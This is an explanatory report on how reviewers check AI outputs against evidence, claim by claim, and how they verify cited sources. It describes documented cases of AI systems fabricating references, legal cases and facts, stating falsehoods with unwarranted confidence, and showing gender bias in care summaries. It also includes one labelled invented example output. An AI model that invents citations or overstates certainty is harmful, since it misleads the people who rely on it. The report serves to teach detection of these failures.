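# Checking AI Outputs Against Evidence: How Reviewers Find Hallucination, Bias, Leakage, Drift and Overconfidence

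## What reviewers check and the five failures they look for

Validating an AI output means comparing it with evidence to decide which parts a reader can rely on. The output might be a summary, a table or an answer to a question. The evidence is a source or record that exists independently of the output and that a reviewer can inspect, such as a court judgment, a dataset or a patient's notes. The reviewer goes through the output one claim at a time, where a claim is a statement that a person can judge by itself, and gives each a verdict: supported, partly supported, contradicted, not found in the source, or not checked. The last verdict is needed so that claims nobody looked at aren't counted as having passed.

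*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article in the Miami Herald, describes an error in Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer at the top of its search results. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported it the next day. The overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Because 1987 sounds plausible, a reviewer would have to open the links to find that none of them settles the date.

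### Why sounding right settles nothing

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the training sentences true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language and approximates their overall pattern. It notes that errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because both follow consistent rules, but birthdays follow no such rules. A model that lacks someone's birthday can still write a fluent sentence giving a date, because it can predict the form of the sentence without knowing the date.

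OpenAI argues that later stages of training remove such guesses only partly because most tests give a wrong guess the same zero as "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and their preferences steer much of this later training.

An output can be polished without being supported by evidence. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a training chapter for researchers, points out that an invented citation looks exactly like a real one. *Diptych* (2026), a study of an AI tool that compares recordings for music producers, offers a small test of this. The tool's later judgments were often longer and more technical than its earlier ones, citing tempo in beats per minute and stereo width, but expert support for them did not rise to match.

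Wording may carry a little information about accuracy. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified some phrases associated with lower model confidence and higher accuracy, but they appeared only sporadically across models. This is of little use to a reviewer, who would still need to check whether the cited page contains the claim even if a phrase reliably indicated better odds of a correct answer.

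Asking a second model is better, but it has limits. According to MIDAS, disagreement between two models is worth investigating, while agreement adds only modest confidence. One reason is that models can learn from the same bad sources. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog posts and two research reports about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. At least one of the reports stated that the whole paper was invented. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT all treated the condition as real, so anyone who had checked one chatbot against the other two would have found agreement.

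Models are also mediocre judges of other models' answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had one person label 900 answers to quiz-style questions as factually correct or not, and a second person independently label 300 of them. The two people scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Every automated method agreed with the human labels substantially less than that, including seven model judges, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The instructions were part of the problem. Many judges marked correct answers as hallucinated because the answers included true details that the short reference answer lacked. A prompt that asked about factual correctness instead improved agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model.

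### Faithful and true

Reviewers check whether a statement is faithful and whether it is true. A statement is faithful if the supplied or cited source supports it, even if that source is wrong, and true if it matches the world. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) took this distinction from work by Maynez and colleagues. Some researchers at the time used the two words interchangeably because they treated the input document as the standard of fact.

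A statement can be faithful to its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, according to the Miami Herald article, Google's answer ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory. A reviewer who compares that answer with Germain's post can correctly mark it "supported", but that verdict doesn't establish whether the contest happened.

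A true statement can also be unfaithful to its source. If the Marley overview had given the right date but linked only to the daughter's Facebook post, the date would have been true but missing from the cited source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but contradicts the document.

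True answers with inadequate sources seem to be common. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI checkers, tested Google's overviews on 4,326 searches in February 2026. About 91% of the answers were correct, but 56% of those correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble what people search for. Errors in the answer key would mainly affect the accuracy figure, since whether a page supports a sentence does not depend on the key. The objection about unrealistic questions applies to both figures. Oumi also had to assume that Google's system used only the passages it linked to, although readers checking an answer have only those passages too.

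### The five failures

*Hallucination* is content presented as fact that the evidence does not support, including invented sources. OpenAI researchers, including Adam Tauman Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

Definitions of hallucination vary. OpenAI uses the word only for plausible falsehoods, while Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also include logical contradictions. Bang and colleagues measure hallucination against the model's input and training data, so a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it says Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. That distinction makes sense for developers, but reviewers can rarely inspect training data and have to work from evidence. Under the evidence-based definition, a true claim missing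 from its cited source is unfaithful to that source, but it stops counting as a hallucination once the reviewer finds support elsewhere.

*Overconfidence* is expressing more certainty than the evidence or past accuracy justifies. In late 2025, a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read in the AI overview that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly below the overview.

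*Bias* is a systematic tilt in what an output includes, how it frames that content, or how it treats comparable people or cases. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people in London and had models summarize the original and swapped versions. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure.

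*Leakage* occurs when information that should have been kept out reaches an output, a test or a reviewer and makes a result look better supported than it is. Suppose a hospital builds a private test from published case reports that are already in a model's training text. The model can score well by recalling the reports, and the score will look like evidence of diagnostic skill.

"Leakage" has at least three uses in the literature. In machine learning generally, it occurs when a model is developed using information that would be unavailable for the real prediction (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026). For instance, one patient's records might be in both the training data and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields. When they corrected the errors in studies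 that predict civil wars, complex models lost nearly all their advantage over a decades-old statistical method.

Work on language models often uses "leakage" more narrowly than this report does, to mean test questions that turn up in training data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) counts both exact copies and items with the same meaning. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any answer information that arrives by a route other than the ability under test. Privacy specialists use the word for the disclosure of confidential data, as does *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026). In this report, leakage includes a reviewer seeing the expected answer before judging the output. It does not include an exposed patient name, which is a serious failure but does not make a result look better supported.

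*Drift* is change in a model, text, source or reviewing standard over time or over repeated processing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the leading models of that spring had corrupted an average of 25% of the document's content.

Of the two words, "drift" has more meanings. Zhou separates data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) writes concept drift as P<sub>t</sub>(X, y) ≠ P<sub>t+1</sub>(X, y), meaning that the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes y differs from one time to the next. That distribution equals P(X) × P(y | X), so the formula covers both data drift and concept drift as Zhou defines them. The same survey uses "semantic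 drift" for text that strays from its subject as it gets longer.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, uses "drift" to mean differences between repeated runs of one prompt. Even with randomness set to zero, the number of distinct answers from the small model gpt-4o-mini was about 24% of the number of runs. Such variation has no direction and does not count as drift in this report. It still matters when testing for drift, because a reviewer who compares one answer from March with one from June may be seeing only this variation.

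Each failure calls for a different check, and every check has a blind spot.

| Failure | Check that finds it | What that check cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Open the source and compare it with the output, claim by claim | Errors in the source itself, and relevant facts the output left out |
| Overconfidence | Set the wording beside the strength of the evidence; over many outputs, compare stated confidence with the share that proved right | Which particular statements at a given confidence are wrong |
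| Bias | Change one detail, such as gender, and compare the outputs; list what the source contains and the output omits | A tilt present in both versions, or one that the source already has |
| Leakage | Trace what the model, test and reviewer had access to; retest with new or altered items | Exposure through training data that the developer has not disclosed |
| Drift | Repeat a fixed set of questions on a schedule; compare an edited text with the original | Errors that were already there at the first measurement |

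### What a single output can reveal

A reviewer with one output and its sources can find a hallucination. They can also find overconfidence when the wording is stronger than the evidence supports, as it was with Hogan. Numerical confidence is harder to check. One wrong answer given at 90% confidence proves very little, because even a well-calibrated system, one whose stated confidence matches the share of its statements that prove right, should be wrong on one such answer in ten.

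Reviewers also need many answers to see how readily a model guesses. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini and its gpt-5-thinking-mini had similar accuracy, at 24% and 22%. But o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

A reviewer can spot some bias in a single output by reading the whole source and noticing what the output dropped, but unequal treatment usually isn't visible in one output. A summary that plays down one woman's care needs may just look brief, and Rickman needed paired records to show a pattern.

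Leakage is even harder to detect from the result alone. Angulo and colleagues compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Because the scores are the same, the examiner has to investigate how each student got there. Occasionally a single case reveals leakage, as when a supposed forecast relies on a record dated after the prediction.

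Detecting drift takes at least two measurements. Oumi tested Google's overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, so the overviews became more reliable but harder to check. Companies that build on someone else's model face the same problem. Zhou notes that a provider's update can change a product's behavior without any visible change in the product's own code. A reviewer who wants to catch such changes has to save the questions, outputs and verdicts from the start, because earlier answers can't be collected later.

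## Splitting an output into claims and choosing which to check

A verdict applies to one claim, but a sentence of an AI output often contains several. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found about five claims per sentence in encyclopedia-style answers from five models. A grading model that compared the answers with Wikipedia marked 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies correct, but only 46% of the sentences. The 72% excludes subjective claims, which may explain part of the gap, but one wrong date can also make a sentence with four correct facts count as incorrect.

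Verdicts on claims are also more consistent than verdicts on sentences. When a second model regraded samples of the same material, its agreement with the first (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences.

### An invented example

The following trial and the AI output about it are invented, and later sections reuse them. A hospital ran a trial with 240 adults over 65, 120 in an exercise programme and 120 not in it. Over 12 months, 30 people in the exercise group fell, compared with 40 in the other group. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from -3.1 to 19.8. Nine people were injured while exercising. The researchers did not measure balance, and they write that the programme "may" help.

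A user asks an AI tool how hospitals can prevent falls, and it writes:

> In a trial of 240 older adults, an exercise programme cut falls by 25% [1]. It works by improving balance [1]. A 2024 trial confirmed the result [2]. Hospitals should adopt the programme.

The first citation leads to the hospital's trial.

### From sentences to claims

The reviewer starts by numbering every sentence, even those that seem to contain nothing checkable, so that none is missed. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three people labeled 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, and 63% contained a factual claim. On a scale much like Cohen's kappa, the labelers' agreement on this yes-or-no question was only 0.44 when they began practicing, but it had reached 0.72 by the last round. Reviewers who work as a team should therefore label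 a few of the same sentences and discuss their disagreements before they start.

The next step is to split each sentence wherever one part could be right and another wrong. The first sentence of the example gives the size of a trial and the effect of a programme, so it becomes two claims. Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York divides into two claims, but that further splitting could produce "California exists".

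It makes sense to stop splitting a claim when its parts no longer need separate evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this with automated checkers. On one dataset, splitting raised accuracy when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the same evidence. On another, adding parts without matching evidence made the checker clearly worse.

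Short claims may not need splitting. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) gave models short claims with the relevant evidence. With the study's main model, checking each claim whole scored 86.2 out of 100, while the three splitting methods scored between 81.1 and 85.9. *MiniCheck* (2024) had already found that splitting multiplied the cost of checking by two to four without a consistent gain in accuracy. But both experiments scored only the final verdict, and a reviewer correcting an output also needs to know which part is wrong.

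A claim also has to make sense on its own, so the reviewer fills in who, when and which group it refers to. Claimify, a splitting tool that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a checker can tell them from the output's own words. The added words should come from the rest of the output or the user's question, never from the source used to check the claim. The hospital's trial lasted 12 months, but the AI gives no period, so a reviewer who adds "over 12 months" to the claim corrects the output before judging it.

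Missing context can be hard to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about views Smith gave on a podcast about electric vehicles. A search might show that Smith opposes regulation of AI, and the reviewer would then mark an accurate sentence as contradicted. They test for missing context by asking whether adding it would change the verdict. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount in favor of Bush needs no added context, because only one court fits.

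Splitting a sentence into claims should also preserve the links between facts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists a sentence's relationships, such as cause, time, comparison, negation, and who said what, before splitting it. For example, splitting "It works by improving balance" into "the programme works" and "the programme improves balance" would lose the claim that the programme works because it improves balance.

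Finally, the reviewer sets aside opinion and labels what remains. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the stars and the stripes are checkable and "iconic" is not. Setting an opinion aside means marking it as opinion, not deleting it, since a reader may still take it for fact. Every other item is a sourced fact, an inference (a statement that no source makes and that the output derives from others) or a recommendation. The exercise output gives five items:

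| Label | Claim, with restored context in brackets | How the output presents it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | [The exercise trial] included 240 older adults | Sourced fact, first citation |
| C2 | [In that trial,] an exercise programme cut falls by 25% | Sourced fact, first citation |
| C3 | [The exercise programme] works by improving balance | Sourced fact, first citation |
| C4 | A 2024 trial confirmed the result [of the exercise trial] | Sourced fact, second citation |
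| C5 | Hospitals should adopt [the exercise programme] | Recommendation, no citation |

C4 still contains both the assertion that a 2024 trial exists and the assertion that it confirmed the result. The reviewer can leave them together until they have found the trial, because the second can't be checked without it.

The labels are provisional because they record how the output presents a statement, and a statement with a citation may turn out to be an inference once the reviewer opens the source. Other inferences are visible from the start. If the AI had added that a hospital with 1,200 such patients would see 100 fewer of them fall each year, it would have derived that number from the trial's results, and the reviewer would have to check both the derivation and the facts it relies on. C5 also rests on other claims, so the reviewer notes which ones, even though C5 itself can't be true or false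 in the way C1 can.

### Where splitting goes wrong

Evidence for one part of a compound claim can lead a reviewer to accept the whole claim. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a splitting tool for automated fact-checkers, explains that strong support for two parts of a claim can hide a contradiction in the third. In the exercise output, a reviewer who treats the first sentence as one claim will find "240" in the trial report within seconds, and may mark the 25% as correct without checking it.

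Magomere and colleagues' results suggest that splitting answers into more claims can catch many more unsupported answers but also raise many more false alarms. They tested an existing tool, DyDecomp, on long Copilot answers that human annotators had marked as supported or unsupported. DyDecomp produced fewer than two claims per answer, and the checks that followed passed 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. With their own tool, which produced about 31 claims per answer, the checks caught 50% of the unsupported answers but passed only 61% of the supported ones. The two tools worked with different checking models, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

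A reviewer who needs one verdict for a whole sentence can use the rule in *CREDENCE*. The sentence is contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part of it, unresolved if no part is contradicted but at least one is unresolved, and supported only if every part is supported. A majority vote among the parts could mark a sentence as supported even when the evidence contradicts one of them.

Splitting can also strip away qualifiers. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a tool that reduces text to subject, relation and object, split this into several claims, one of which was simply that France has a population of 64.5 million. Anyone who compared that claim with a total that includes the overseas departments would report an error that was not in the original sentence.

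Liu and colleagues ran three tools on 200 long GPT-4 answers and had a model judge whether each claim kept the meaning of the original text. RefChecker's claims did so 92.9% of the time, VeriScore's 97.0%, and those from their own tool, TriQua, 98.5%. TriQua attaches qualifiers such as the year to the main fact as separate parts that can each be checked. A second judging model gave lower figures but ranked the tools in the same order. VeriScore scored higher than TriQua on whether claims made sense by themselves, with 98.0% compared with 95.4%.

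Hedges are qualifiers too, and some splitting rules remove them on purpose. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tell their splitter to exclude speculative language such as "may" and "likely", so "This approach likely improved performance by 15%" yields no claim. This rule makes sense for counting invented facts, but it works poorly for checking overconfidence, which requires comparing the output's hedges with the source's. If the AI had written that the programme "may cut falls by 25%", the rule would have dropped the most important claim in the output.

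Omitted claims are worse than badly worded ones because they get no verdict, not even "not checked". Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into pieces of information and counted how many checkable pieces each claim-extraction tool missed. VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable pieces, Claimify 12% and DnD 8%. DnD missed so few partly because it extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including 97% of those that people had labeled as containing no factual claim.

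To catch omissions from the finished list, a reviewer can cross out everything in the original output that a listed claim covers. Any name, number, date or causal word left over belongs to a claim missing from the list. This check doesn't catch facts that the output itself omits, such as the nine exercise injuries, which a reviewer can find only by reading the source.

### How Claimify handles ambiguity, and how good the splits are

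Some sentences can't be split correctly because they have more than one meaning. Earlier tools either ignored this ambiguity or treated it as always resolvable from context. Claimify first uses a language model to discard sentences with nothing checkable and trim opinion from the rest. Before writing any claims, it checks for two kinds of ambiguity. The first is unclear reference. In "They will update the policy next year", the reader may not know who "they" are, which policy is meant or which year is next. The second is unclear grammar. If AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", both companies could have gained in both fields, or each in one.

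Claimify then checks whether a group of readers, given the question and the surrounding text, would probably agree on one meaning. They would if the text said that Company A builds solar panels and Company B cuts farms' water use, but not if it only called both companies "environmental pioneers". When readers would probably not agree, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear. This happened to 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model used.

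A human reviewer is right not to guess what an ambiguous sentence means, but shouldn't drop it from the list. Dropping it also removes it from the count of unchecked claims, so vague writing would make an output look cleaner. It is better to keep the sentence, write down its possible meanings and mark it "not checked" until someone settles which one applies. C2 needs this treatment because "cut falls by 25%" could refer to the number of falls or to the number of people who fell.

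Claimify also has a known weakness with missing dates. It may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because the sentence contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check that claim without knowing the period. Metropolitansky and Larson decided against rejecting all such sentences because so many texts leave out dates. A human reviewer can add "[period not stated]" to the claim.

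The claims that these tools do extract mostly match the text. In the Copilot test, 99% of Claimify's 12,406 claims followed from the original sentence and its context. Bouchard and colleagues got a similar result when two of them read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the answer it came from. Thirteen made sense only with the surrounding text, and Gemini missed three claims that it should have extracted. The answers gave encyclopedic facts about subjects such as people, chemical elements and mountains, and were probably easier to split than an argument or a policy memo.

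The count of 13 claims with missing context, about 3%, is probably too low, because the two readers could only count gaps they noticed. Metropolitansky and Larson instead searched the web for each claim twice, once as written and once with all its context restored. For every tool they tried, about one claim in five either got a different verdict or was accepted on evidence that did not support the fuller version. Some of those differences may come only from different search results. Still, it makes sense to spend more time restoring context than rereading claims for accuracy.

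Software can also produce too many claims, and each extra claim requires another search and another verdict. Magomere and colleagues had three raters judge splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. An older method, FActScore, covered the content well, but its claims overlapped heavily and included trivia, such as a statement that 12 February 2025 is a date. It averaged 23 claims per input across the six test settings, compared with eight for the researchers' own tool.

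For ordinary prose, a software-generated list of claims is a reasonable first draft. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found that ChatGPT and human annotators split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. Where they differed, ChatGPT usually produced more claims.

### Choosing what to check

Checking everything is the obvious choice for the exercise output, which has four factual claims and two citations. At an assumed three minutes per claim, this takes 12 minutes. Long outputs take much longer to check. Zhan and colleagues audited 20 runs of research agents, AI systems that plan, search the web and write a report over many steps. Each run contained roughly 286 claims and 155 planned actions, for a total of about 8,800 items. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours. Two annotators each went through all the runs, and the team repeated the process three times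 as it corrected its automated checker.

Those hours are closer to a minimum than to a typical figure. The annotators checked whether software had copied and split the runs correctly, whether each action fitted the user's request, and whether later errors resulted from earlier ones. They did not have to open a source for every claim and find the relevant passage, which takes far longer than 20 seconds. At three minutes per claim, checking the 286 claims of a single run this way would take about 14 hours.

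Checking by consequence means starting with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that human fact-checkers often work this way because their resources are limited. In the exercise output, C5 is the consequential statement because a hospital might act on it. C5 depends most on C2, and then on C4, which makes C2 look more secure. C3 matters less to the decision, and a small mistake in C1 would hardly affect it.

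Ranking takes time as well. At 10 to 20 seconds each, a reviewer would need 48 to 95 minutes to rank 286 claims. Ranking also depends on judgment. Metropolitansky and Larson left "check-worthiness" out of Claimify because they consider it subjective.

The choice of which claims to check should depend on how likely each is to be wrong, as well as on the consequences of an error. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a Lehigh University course that teaches students to verify every reference a general chatbot generates from memory. When a specialized tool extracts data from papers it holds, students check a 25% stratified sample, drawn separately from each category of item. Gogovi justifies the difference with a reported error rate of 30% to 50% for bibliographic details that chatbots recall from memory. That range comes from earlier research,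 so a team should measure the error rates of its own current tools before adopting the same split.

A random sample needs no ranking and doesn't depend on the reviewer's hunches about where errors lie. It can indicate how common errors are across the whole output, but it can't show that the claims outside the sample are correct. If one claim among 286 is wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 10% chance of including it. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) warns against treating a partial audit as proof that the whole output is reliable, and recommends either checking more claims as their number grows or limiting the length of the output. Asking the AI for a shorter answer is therefore a reasonable way to keep a review manageable. The study sampled claims uniformly and assumed that reviewers judge every sampled claim correctly, so real audits will do somewhat worse.

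| Approach | Labor for one run with 286 claims, at three minutes per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | About 14 hours | Spends as long on trivial claims as on vital ones |
| Check the 30 most consequential claims | About 2.3 to 3.1 hours, including the ranking | Misses errors in claims that the reviewer wrongly ranked as minor |
| Check 30 claims at random | About 1.5 hours | May skip the claim on which a decision rests |

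When someone will act on a long output, a reviewer with limited time usually does best to check the consequential claims first and then a small random sample of the rest. Errors in the sample are a reason to distrust the ranking of claims by consequence and to check more of them. All other claims stay marked "not checked", and the recipient should be able to see which ones they are.

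## Checking that cited sources exist and are current

A reviewer has to find a source before comparing a claim with it. In the exercise output, C4 ("A 2024 trial confirmed the result") depends on the second citation. Suppose this citation lists three authors, a title about exercise and falls in hospital patients, a journal, the year 2024 and a DOI (the permanent code a publisher assigns to an article).

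### Five steps, from the identifier to the origin

The reviewer first resolves the identifier by entering the DOI, web address or case number and seeing where it leads. The DOI in C4 opens a paper about hip surgery. A mistyped digit could cause this, so the mismatch doesn't settle whether the trial exists. A program that tested only whether the DOI works would have accepted the citation.

In the second step, the reviewer searches for the title and compares the cited authors, year and venue (the journal, conference or court) with any record found. For C4, neither a scholarly index nor a general search engine returns the title. The journal exists and one listed author studies falls, but the journal's 2024 issues contain no such article. Because the claim is about a trial, the reviewer also searches public clinical trial registries, in case the output garbled the reference to a real trial, and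 finds no match.

When a source turns up, the third step is to open the work itself, because a search result or an entry in someone else's reference list shows only that somebody has mentioned it.

Fourth, the reviewer checks whether the source has been retracted, corrected, replaced or overturned. Journals post retractions and corrections on an article's own page, but copies on other sites may lack them. A preprint, which is a paper posted before peer review, may have a later version with different numbers. Agencies replace their guidelines, and higher courts overturn judgments. Sometimes an older version is the right one to check against. If an output describes what a guideline recommended in 2020, the reviewer checks it against the 2020 text and then considers whether a reader would mistake it for current advice.

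The last step is to ask where the source got its content. The reports on "bixonimania", an eye condition that researchers made up to test chatbots, were real documents that anyone could open, so they would pass the first three steps. The reviewer can look for a named author and for original data or a link to a primary document. The reviewer can also look up a few of the source's own references, since a page that cites nonexistent works may well contain AI text that nobody checked. It also helps to check whether two sources report the same data. "Confirmed" in C4 implies a second, independent trial. If the 2024 article had existed but reported on the same 240 patients, it would not have confirmed the finding.

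The reviewer marks C4 "not found in the source", notes that the source is missing, and lists the places they searched. "Contradicted" would be too strong, because no evidence shows that the trial didn't happen, and "not checked" would be untrue. C5, the recommendation that hospitals adopt the programme, now rests on one trial.

### Why an invented reference looks right

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model asked for references combines names, venues and terms that often occur together in a field. In machine learning, it might combine the author "Vaswani" with the conference NeurIPS and a plausible title. A reader who recognizes the author and the conference may feel that they have checked the reference, but they can't tell that the combination is false without looking it up.

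The same thing happens with legal citations. The Denver Gazette (2026) quotes a lawyer named Amarsingh, who had to explain seven nonexistent cases to a court. She had asked ChatGPT for a decision to support an argument, from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver. It gave her "a 10th Circuit sounding case name" and attributed a made-up argument to the case.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the models invented between 14% and 95% of them. The researchers scored how closely each title matched a real one, where 1 is identical. Half of the generated references scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 0.4% of references taken from real papers. The other half had titles almost identical to real ones, and many of these references were presumably correct. But a reference with a matching title can still have the wrong authors, year or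 journal, so the second step covers all four.

Few people seem to check references. In Xu and colleagues' survey, which had 94 valid responses from researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Among those who review papers for journals and conferences, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly. About three quarters of all respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors. The sample is small, and the true figures could be higher because people tend to understate their own carelessness. Lack of time partly explains why references go unchecked, since a paper may have 30 to 50 of them and reviewers are usually unpaid.

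### How many invented references get through

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal articles. Their software compared each title with two large indexes. It then discarded references that did not look academic, extracted misread titles again, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

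A reference that stayed unmatched after all of this could still be real, so the researchers estimated invented references from the rise in the overall unmatched share instead of classifying each reference. Their baseline was the share before 2023, which reflects ordinary mistakes and gaps in the indexes. The share was fairly stable through late 2022 and then rose sharply. For example, if 5 in every 1,000 references went unmatched in 2022 and 9 in every 1,000 in 2025, the estimate would be 4 invented references per 1,000. The actual excess in August 2025 was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN.

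The data ended in August. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to the end of the year and estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, which has a low rate of invented references but very many references overall.

This method assumes that the baseline would have stayed flat without AI, which nobody can observe. The excess was larger in papers and fields whose wording showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the assumption. The estimate is probably too low, because it counts only invented titles and the software accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented reference that several authors had copied would therefore count as real.

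Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. Reviewers who stop at the search listing will accept these works because they won't discover that there is nothing to open.

Preprint moderators and journals stop only a minority of invented references. About 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions passed moderation and appeared on the site. Moderators don't set out to audit reference lists, and they probably stopped the rest by rejecting manuscripts for other faults. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The journal figure is more informative, because editors and peer reviewers had a full round of review in which to notice the invented references.

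Most affected papers contain only a few invented references, so spot checks can easily miss them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A well-known author's name doesn't show that a reference is real, because the invented references disproportionately credited prominent and male authors. Looking up a title takes far less time than checking a claim against a source, so it makes sense to look up every reference, even when the reviewer can check only a sample of the claims.

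### When a search finds nothing

In the audit, 4.9% of references failed the first search. The software then removed non-academic items and corrected misread titles, which left 1.54% unmatched before the Google Scholar search. So roughly two thirds of the first failures did not indicate fabricated references.

Xu and colleagues measured this problem by hand. Their software checked 2.2 million references from papers at eight computer science venues and flagged 2,530. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged references and confirmed 739 as invalid. The other 1,791 were fewer than one in every thousand references checked, but more than twice the number of confirmed cases. When nearly all references are real, even a very accurate tool will produce many false alarms.

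An invalid reference isn't necessarily an AI invention either. On average, 0.89% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 contained at least one, compared with 1.61% in 2025, and the earliest of these papers predate ChatGPT. Authors have long copied references, including the mistakes in them, from each other without reading the works. Before suggesting that anyone made up a reference, a reviewer should therefore write "could not find", list the places searched, and ask whoever supplied the output for a copy of the work.

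A dead link may point to a page that has gone offline or to one that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages, to tell these apart. They counted a failed address as a real page that had disappeared if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it held none. Across ten models, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses failed and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

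Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds. That seems too confident, because the archive doesn't save every page, and a real page it missed would count as invented. Automated checks can also mistake live pages for dead ones. Academic publishers often block automated requests, and when the researchers tried a sample of blocked addresses in a browser, nearly all worked. A person who gets an error from a link checker should open the page in a browser before looking for an archived copy.

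A long list of links doesn't show that the sources were checked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent cited about 113 links per question, the most of any system in the comparison, and also had the highest share with no archived copy, at 13.3%. OpenAI's research agent cited about 41 per question, and only 3.5% had no archived copy. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it retrieved them from an out-of-date index rather than inventing them.

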